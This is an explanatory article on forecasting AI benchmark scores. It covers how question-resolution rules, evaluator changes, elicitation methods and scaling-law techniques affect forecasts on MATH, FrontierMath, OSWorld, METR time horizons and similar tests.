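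Developers can game a fixed protocol by training for it. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its 50% time horizon was only 59 minutes. The model had failed everything in the two-to-four-hour range, which contained only six samples, mostly from hacking contests. Training on hacking-contest puzzles could have lengthened the horizon noticeably.

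Backdating counts a later result from the day the model came out, so it comes closest to measuring latent capability. For example, the original GPT-3's 2022 result on MultiArith with worked steps would count from 2020. This rule favours forecasters who think existing models can do more than their scores show. It never produces a final "no", because somebody may later find a better prompt. People can also keep trying prompts until one succeeds by luck, or use fine-tuning that teaches the model the ability they claim to have found.

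### One forecast under each rule

Suppose model A comes out in January and scores 40%, and model B comes out in June and scores 55%. In September, a new prompt raises A's score to 62%. A forecaster had given a 20% chance to "60% by 30 June". The table assumes that the named evaluator uses the January prompt throughout and gets the same 40% and 55%.

| Rule | When did a model reach 60%? | "60% by 30 June" | Brier score |
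|---|---|---|---|
| Release-time score | Not yet | No | 0.04 |
| Best published score | September | No | 0.04 |
| Fixed protocol | Not yet | No | 0.04 |
| Backdating | January | Yes | 0.64 |

If the deadline had been 30 September, the best-published rule would also have resolved the forecast as "yes", giving a Brier score of 0.64. The release-time and fixed-protocol rules would still have given 0.04.

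On 1 July, the answer to the backdated question also looked like "no". The forecaster's score went from 0.04 to 0.64 in September, although neither model had changed. A backdated question therefore needs a second date, after which new evidence no longer counts. If that date had been 31 August, the answer would have stayed "no".

Forecasters can use the relationship between the rules to check their own probabilities. A launch score that is public by the deadline also counts as a published score. Any score published by then also counts under backdating, as long as the model itself is out. So a consistent forecaster needs

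P(release-time) ≤ P(best published) ≤ P(backdated).

Suppose a forecaster believes that a score of 60% has a 20% chance of being published by the deadline, and that a backdated question has a 45% chance of resolving "yes". If the forecaster misreads the backdated question and answers 20%, the expected Brier score is 0.45 × 0.64 + 0.55 × 0.04 = 0.31. Answering 45% would lower it to 0.25. Answering p while believing q adds (p − q)² to the expected score, so a forecaster who misreads the question can expect a worse score even under a rule that rewards honest probabilities.

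### Calculators and votes on MATH

Matthew Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, to predict the best score by 2025. The question opened in December 2021 and resolved at 94.8%.

In August 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. Forecasters disagreed about whether such a result counted. One saw nothing in the Metaculus question's text that ruled it out. Someone who had helped collect MATH's human scores replied that a comment under Barnett's question had specified the restriction in early 2022, but conceded that another Metaculus question might lack it.

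The ban made sense because the contests behind MATH don't allow calculators, and a short program can solve some of the problems by trying 1,000 possible answers until one works. But forecasters could easily miss the rule because it appeared only in a comment.

Steinhardt's questions for Hypermind counted the highest credibly claimed score, with some restrictions on training data. They allowed majority voting, and for June 2023 Steinhardt used a score of 69.6% from a fine-tuned GPT-4. The paper that reported this score also reported nearly 80% with a better way of choosing among the model's answers, but Steinhardt excluded that result because the method relied on training data that the rules didn't permit. With looser rules, the question would have resolved at the higher score.

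Even a forecast about the record score on a well-known test can take time to settle. The Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed in June 2025 and was due to resolve on 29 August, but it was still unresolved in October.

### A model built after the exam

A forecast can be as unclear about dates as about methods. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market, grew out of a disagreement between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Its rules required an AI made before the olympiad it was tested on. But Yudkowsky had also written that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025, and a model finished in November 2025 could meet that condition by solving the problems from July's olympiad.

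One trader thought it fair to test a new model on the latest olympiad if its training data didn't include the questions. Another replied that a company might say it had filtered them out, which would be very hard to do reliably. The same trader complained that the market was biased towards "yes" because that outcome required only one of the two researchers to declare a success.

Testing an old model with a new prompt avoids the argument about training data if the questions are newer than the model and it can't look up the answers. The model must also still be available in its original form, but developers often withdraw old versions.

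### Two scores for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model on FrontierMath, when the previous record was 2%. Epoch AI, which maintains the test, later evaluated o3 itself and got 18.7% at best. Differences in the model version, the software or the token budget could explain the gap between the two results, so each may be correct for its own protocol.

The gap can make forecasts based on the announced score too high. AI Digest, which ran the survey of forecasts for 2025, gave 24% as the score after o3's announcement but settled the question at 40.7%, using Epoch AI's tests. By Epoch AI's measurements, the best score had risen by 22 points. A forecaster who predicted that rise exactly and added it to 24% would have answered 46%, about five points too high. Epoch AI found that forecasts made after the o3 announcement were slightly too high overall, and the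 change of evaluator could account for much of that.

The betting market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, which was based on the survey question, specified that it would "use AI Digest as its source". Traders bet on ranges such as 40–45% and 45–50%, and a score on a boundary would count towards the higher range. The 40.7% result was 0.7 points above a boundary, which is about two problems on a 300-problem test and much smaller than the disagreement over o3.

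A threshold far from the likely result is safer. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved "no". The reasons forecasters listed included a recent result of 49%, a ban on tools, and a probable 10% error rate in the official answers, which would limit even a perfect solver to about 90%. In the betting market, 49% would have fallen into a higher range than 40.7%, but both are far below 85%.

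### Changing tests and missing sources

The survey's result for OSWorld, a test of simple tasks on a computer, rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had assessed the forecasts. The median forecast was 60%, so the error doubled from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The answer to a question about passing 70% would have changed from "no" to "yes".

OSWorld also changed during the year. An update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and its maintainers have since rewritten the instructions for 10% of them. Ten percent of tasks, possibly including some of the rewritten ones, depend on live web pages. A forecaster who extended a trend from January was therefore partly forecasting results on a different test.

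RE-Bench had a less obvious problem, which was that the survey's result of 1.13 came from only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Each task has its own maximum score, and the seven maximums average 1.82. Leaving out two tasks could put that average anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two. The official result was close to the median forecast, but the same model might have scored noticeably higher or lower on all seven tasks.

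Sometimes the source needed to settle a forecast disappears. Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark records from research papers, closed in July 2025. Many questions had relied on it to identify the state of the art, and without it somebody has to find another list or judge the papers directly. Similarly, a question in the 2025 survey about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high had no answer because OpenAI removed the category that April.

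### METR's changing time horizons

METR's time horizons are a good test of the fixed-protocol rule, because METR has changed its tasks, software and statistics while the models stayed the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Earlier estimate | January 2026 estimate | Change |
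|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but together they made progress look faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. At the old rate, horizons would grow about 4.6-fold in a year, and at the new rate about 6.9-fold.

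METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and the oldest would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The new software also gave somewhat different results on the old tasks. The horizon for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR attributes only a small share of the overall changes to the software, and some of the differences on the old tasks are probably due to chance.

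On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Two days later, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a 20% cut had produced that figure, the earlier one would have been 15 hours, and the answer to whether the model's horizon exceeded 14 hours would have changed from yes to no.

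Cotra, who works at METR, made a forecast on 14 January, before any of these changes. The median forecast for the longest 50% horizon by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks, so those tasks can no longer be used to settle the forecast across most of the range Cotra considered likely.

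In November, METR introduced harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also covers open-ended work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The 27-hour result is close to Cotra's median, but it comes from tasks added to the suite after Cotra made the forecast.

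METR staff had earlier answered an informal poll about the year-end horizon, with wording that allowed for such a change: the question applied only if METR was still reporting "something analogous to today's time horizon metric". People can disagree about whether the November tasks are analogous, but a question tied to the January tasks would have no reliable answer at 27 hours.

Growth rates may be safer to forecast than horizons. In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human completion times behind METR's estimates. Taking failed human attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28–47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more. However, changing the tasks in January had changed the doubling time by more than 10%. METR may also have good reason to change its statistics again, because Nguyen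 and Fithian found that a more flexible curve better predicted results held back from the fitting.

### What to fix in advance

A question writer should settle these points before anyone makes a forecast:

- **The test.** Name the version and the exact set of problems, such as the 1,324 hardest test problems in Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, and decide what happens if the maintainers change them.
- **The method.** State which tools a model may use, how many attempts it gets, how it chooses its final answer, and whether there is a limit on cost.
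- **The models.** Decide whether unreleased models count, as Minerva did.
- **The source.** Name who will supply the result, a backup source, and the outcome if nobody runs the test. METR, for example, takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some releases.
- **The dates.** Give the last day for publishing a result. For a backdated question, also give the date by which the model must have come out.
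- **Corrections.** Say how long after the deadline a revised figure can still change the answer. Thirty days would allow time to correct simple errors without leaving the outcome open for a year.

The best-published rule with these limits is usually the right choice for a question about the state of the art. A fixed protocol is better for comparing models, and backdating is better for studying how much ability earlier tests missed.

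A writer can also specify too much. Each added condition makes it less likely that anyone will publish a result that meets them all. If a published result has a 90% chance of meeting each of five independent conditions, it has only a 59% chance of meeting all five. Long rules also reward people for reading rules closely, which isn't the skill most contests are meant to measure.

A very specific rule can also go out of date. A question about GSM8K written in late 2021 might reasonably have required answer-only prompts, since most published tests used them. That question would have excluded the later gains in PaLM's score from step-by-step prompts and voting. METR doesn't use the same software for every model. It chooses and adjusts the software on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, which a question that named one program would rule out.

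Writers should therefore be strict about the conditions that can move a score by many points, mainly tools, attempts, sources and dates. For everything else, they can state what the question is meant to measure and name a judge to decide unforeseen cases on that basis. Asking the same question under two rules is useful when new methods are likely. In the example with models A and B, "60% by 30 September" resolves "yes" under the best-published rule and "no" under the fixed protocol, so comparing the two answers shows that the new prompt made the difference.

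## Did forecasters do better once they knew that scores could rise this way?

Some did much better. The best forecasts of the 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU were close to the results, and so were the median forecasts for most of the benchmarks in a survey about 2025 scores. But in a large tournament that ended in October 2022, months after the papers on step-by-step prompting and majority voting came out, experienced forecasters gave low probabilities to the scores that AI systems later reached.

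### The second year of the MATH contest

In July 2022, just after the first-year miss, Steinhardt published forecasts of the best scores on MATH and MMLU by 30 June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with the results and other people's forecasts. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd expected slightly faster progress and did slightly better.

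Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August, so they could have read Steinhardt's forecasts first. The MATH result fell within their range, but the MMLU result was far outside it. In July their median for MMLU had been 72.5%, below Steinhardt's estimate for a combination of Minerva and Chinchilla. That part of their error came from not using published results. One contestant suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had lowered uninformed forecasters' predictions.

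The MMLU record came from GPT-4, a new model, with five solved examples in the prompt and no written steps, so it did not depend on new elicitation. Google's later test of GPT-4 with 32 step-by-step answers per question suggests that the simpler prompt lowered the score by only about a point.

The MATH record is harder to explain. It came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to write solutions one step per line. Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement in 2022 and later estimated how many percentage points each had contributed.

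| Source | Expected in 2022 | Estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better balance of model size and training data | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More training data overall | overlooked | 2 |
| Better step-by-step solutions | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
| More fine-tuning on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| A better method than majority voting | 8, perhaps 25 | about 10, but disqualified |

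Without the disqualified method, the estimates add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual rise of 19.3. About 11 points of that rise came from GPT-4 being a better model and 8 from the fine-tuning. The 8 is a guess, based on a similar experiment that raised another model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82%. OpenAI's researchers intended the fine-tuning to teach a format, not new skills, so it arguably counts as elicitation. But they fine-tuned a new model, so the result doesn't show that the models of July 2022 could have scored higher.

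Two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill, and a close forecast may show little skill if it was made late. On Barnett's question about the best MATH score by 2025, the Metaculus crowd's final median was 95.05% and the result was 94.8%, but forecasters could update until the day the question resolved.

### Superforecasters and experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI and climate change. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and revised their answers until 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

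The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that later occurred. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

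The experts gave these results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. The experts' advantage may partly reflect optimism about their own fields. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. For example, the experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

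Better probabilities didn't always lead to a much better score. If the olympiad forecast is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts get 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The four misses are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because the same general improvement in models raised scores on all four tests.

Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, though a no-change forecast would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This may help explain why Metaculus found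 that its crowd forecasts on AI questions beat naive baselines.

Forecasters could have known about some of the gains from elicitation, because step-by-step prompting, majority voting and Minerva's result were all public before the tournament closed. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, compared with the 50.3% Minerva had already scored. Steinhardt suggests that some of them may have run out of time. The later practice of training models to reason at length may account for part of the olympiad miss. Separating its effect from other improvements would require testing 2022 models with later methods, which the tournament didn't do.

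### Better medians for 2025

AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast results for the end of 2025. The table gives the score available when the survey opened, the median forecast, the result, and the share of respondents' 80% credible intervals that contained the result.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
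| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

Pooled over the five benchmarks, about 81% of the forecasters' intervals contained the result, almost exactly the share that should have. The OSWorld figure probably predates the late revision of the OSWorld result. Forecasters did worse on revenue, where only 57.7% of their intervals contained the result. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

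Among the benchmarks, forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen explanations and found two likely causes. Some people called the test hard but didn't extrapolate from its existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores because strong hacking abilities would bring scrutiny, which was a mistake about what companies would report rather than what models can do.

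Neither explanation shows how much of the 47-point rise came from new models and how much from new elicitation. Larger token budgets have raised scores on similar hacking tests, so elicitation may have contributed. Separating the two properly would require running models from late 2024 with the software and token budgets of late 2025.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, seven points too high. Some forecasters reasoned that developers would optimise for the test and that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI found these arguments broadly sound and thought the overshoot might be due to chance. In its own runs, the models between them solved 87% of the problems, close to the median forecast, but no single model solved that many.

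OpenAI's announcement of o3 raised the median FrontierMath forecast from roughly 28%, about 30% below the eventual result, to roughly 45%, about 10% above it. The later overestimate may be partly due to the change of evaluator.

The better results don't prove that forecasters had learned from 2022. The survey's respondents were different people from those who had forecast MATH in 2021, and they predicted different tests with more evidence about trends. The survey recruited mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and nearly three-quarters of respondents reported some professional or academic experience with AI.

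### An early look at 2026

The year isn't over, but Cotra has assessed ten forecasts from January in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Cotra gave each of five tasks about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year, and each of five harder tasks about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should be able to do about five of the ten by then.

By 13 August, models had clearly met two of the milestones. One had finished a Pokémon game, and several had solved all six problems at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. Cotra thought AI could probably also make a simple visual novel. She counted a publishable mathematics paper as achieved "in spirit", because models had proved new results but might not have been able to write them up well. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster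 than expected, but noted that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

It was harder to judge whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party. Cotra thought that one might already be able to, but only with more work on its software and more inference compute than anyone would want to use for a party. If so, the ability is latent, and forecasting whether a model could do it is different from forecasting whether anyone has demonstrated it.

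Software forecasts had fallen behind sooner. In March, Cotra was already calling the expectations from January much too conservative. The same month, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimated that, with good elicitation, public models had a 50% time horizon of at least a month on one class of easily checked software tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Redwood used moderately sophisticated software around the models, but it also chose a narrower kind of task than METR did, so elicitation can't explain all of the gap between the two estimates.

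### Predicting the gain from a prompt

If a method already works on weaker models, a forecaster can estimate how much it will help stronger ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using 77 public base models instead of training new ones.

They collected each model's scores on eight standard tests and found that three weighted combinations of those scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. They could then predict accuracy on a different task from the three combinations:

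accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three combinations, and the constants come from fitting the curve. For the prompting experiment, the researchers left GSM8K out of the standard tests, then fitted separate curves to GSM8K scores with answer-only examples, with worked steps and with a vote over five samples. The predicted gain is the gap between two curves.

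To make the curves easier to read, they converted each model's ability into the training compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match it. With C as that compute in units of 10²¹ operations, the fitted curves are

- answers only: σ(1.09 log₁₀C − 4.77);
- worked steps: σ(2.04 log₁₀C − 5.53);
- worked steps and a vote: σ(2.19 log₁₀C − 5.74).

The table gives the GSM8K scores that these formulas predict.

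| Equivalent compute, C | Answers only | Worked steps | Steps and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (Llama-2-7B) | 6% | 17% | 18% |
| 840 (Llama-2-70B) | 17% | 61% | 66% |
| 8,400 | 38% | 92% | 95% |

The predicted gain from worked steps grows from about 10 points to 44 and then 54. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, and the curves accurately predicted the scores of 30 stronger models. Predictions from training compute alone were less reliable.

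They also froze their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models. The forecasts were reasonable overall, but those for answer-only prompts were "a bit off". Any error in the answer-only curve carries over into the predicted gain.

The method wouldn't have helped in 2021, because nobody had published step-by-step scores to fit. In early 2022 its forecasts might have been wrong, because most small models did worse when they wrote out steps. By 2024, developers were training small models on far more data, and their scores were more informative. Ruan and colleagues tested only basic prompting and simple agents, and they did not adjust for contamination.

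In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation. They predicted a model's competitive rating from its release date and then its benchmark score from that rating, after testing this kind of approach on 38 models. For SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026, they forecast 54% with little elicitation and 87% for state-of-the-art agents. They warned that the forecasts might be too low because the method ignored recent gains from inference compute. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the higher forecast was about six points too high. The two forecasts differed by 33 points, much more than that error, which is a good reason to state the elicitation level.

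### Fine-tuning as an early warning

The curves above need models that already show some ability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when models that still score no better than chance would start to improve. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the improvement begin in weaker models, and that using more fine-tuning examples makes it begin in even weaker ones.

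Let L be a model's loss on ordinary text, which falls as the model gets better. Snell and colleagues describe its accuracy on a task as

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

so accuracy stays at a floor B until the loss falls below E, then rises in a straight line. They let the threshold E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + c.

They fit the constants to many fine-tuned versions of a small model, then lower D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the predicted point at which prompting alone will start to work.

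They fitted the curve to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, including GSM8K and MMLU, the predicted loss threshold was well within 0.1 of the true one. That margin can still represent a large difference in model size. In a separate experiment with Llama 2, a difference of 0.15 in loss corresponded to an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters.

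The method also predicts only a short way ahead. On MMLU and GSM8K, it worked with models trained on about a quarter of the compute at which improvement starts, but on the other two tests it needed models trained on about half. Predictions from weaker models failed, and on GSM8K one failure fell between two successes. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that is about five to eleven months of warning. The method predicts the point where improvement starts and isn't designed to predict how high the score will go.

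From their Llama 2 experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that models would begin to solve APPS, a difficult programming test, at 250 to 500 billion parameters. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check this on. They also don't know whether fine-tuning uncovers an existing ability or speeds up the learning of a new one, so an early threshold doesn't prove that an ability is latent.

Even a single fine-tuned score can help forecasters anticipate what a later model will score with prompting alone. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3 scored almost as high as PaLM did the next year with only a step-by-step prompt. But on MATH, the best fine-tuned score in 2021 was far too low to suggest Minerva's result.

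### How much do old models usually gain?

Past gains could provide a starting estimate when there is no curve to fit. For a model m released with elicitation e₀, the gain after t months is

G(t) = S(m, eₜ) − S(m, e₀),

where eₜ is the best elicitation known by then. A forecaster could collect G(12) for many pairs of models and tests, and use the distribution as a base rate.

The well-known cases would make a poor sample because people remember large gains, such as GPT-3's on MultiArith and GPT-4 Turbo's on software flaws. Small gains, such as PaLM's on CommonsenseQA, attract little attention. To get a fair sample, researchers would choose the models and tests at release, before anyone knew which would improve, and retest them all on a fixed date.

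Contamination would be less of a problem in such a study than in a comparison of records. A model whose weights are fixed can't be trained on test questions that leak later, so contamination would not grow unless the model could look up the answers. But developers would have to keep the old models available, and reporting only the best score from many new prompts would still overstate the gain.

### Excuses and bonuses

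Forecasters who missed a method that nobody had published should keep the same scores, because they were forecasting the result, whatever caused it. When judging their skill, we should excuse only some of their mistakes on these grounds. In September 2021, nobody could have been expected to predict Minerva's exact combination of training, prompting and voting. But MATH was new, and the rapid rise in LAMBADA scores had shown how quickly models can improve on a new test. Forecasters therefore had reason to give more probability to a large jump, even without knowing how it would happen.

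Adding a fixed number of points to every forecast to account for hidden capability would be the opposite mistake. On the four percentage-scored benchmarks in the 2025 survey, the median forecasts were off by an average of 10.1 points. Adding 10 points to each would have reduced the average error only to 9.8. Adding 20 points, capped at 100%, would have increased it to about 11.5.

Adding a bonus to a forecast can also count the same gains twice. The trend in the best published scores already includes past improvements in prompts, software and token budgets, so extending it assumes they will continue. A bonus makes more sense for a forecast based on training compute or on scores from a restrictive protocol, because those may not reflect the improvements.

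The possibility of an unknown method mostly affects the upper tail of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and then allows for a 20% chance of a new method that would add 30 points. This raises the median from 50% to 51.6%, the mean from 50% to 56%, and the 95th percentile from 58% to 83%. A forecaster who instead shifted the whole distribution up by 6 points would be centred 6 points too high if no method appeared and 24 points too low if one did.
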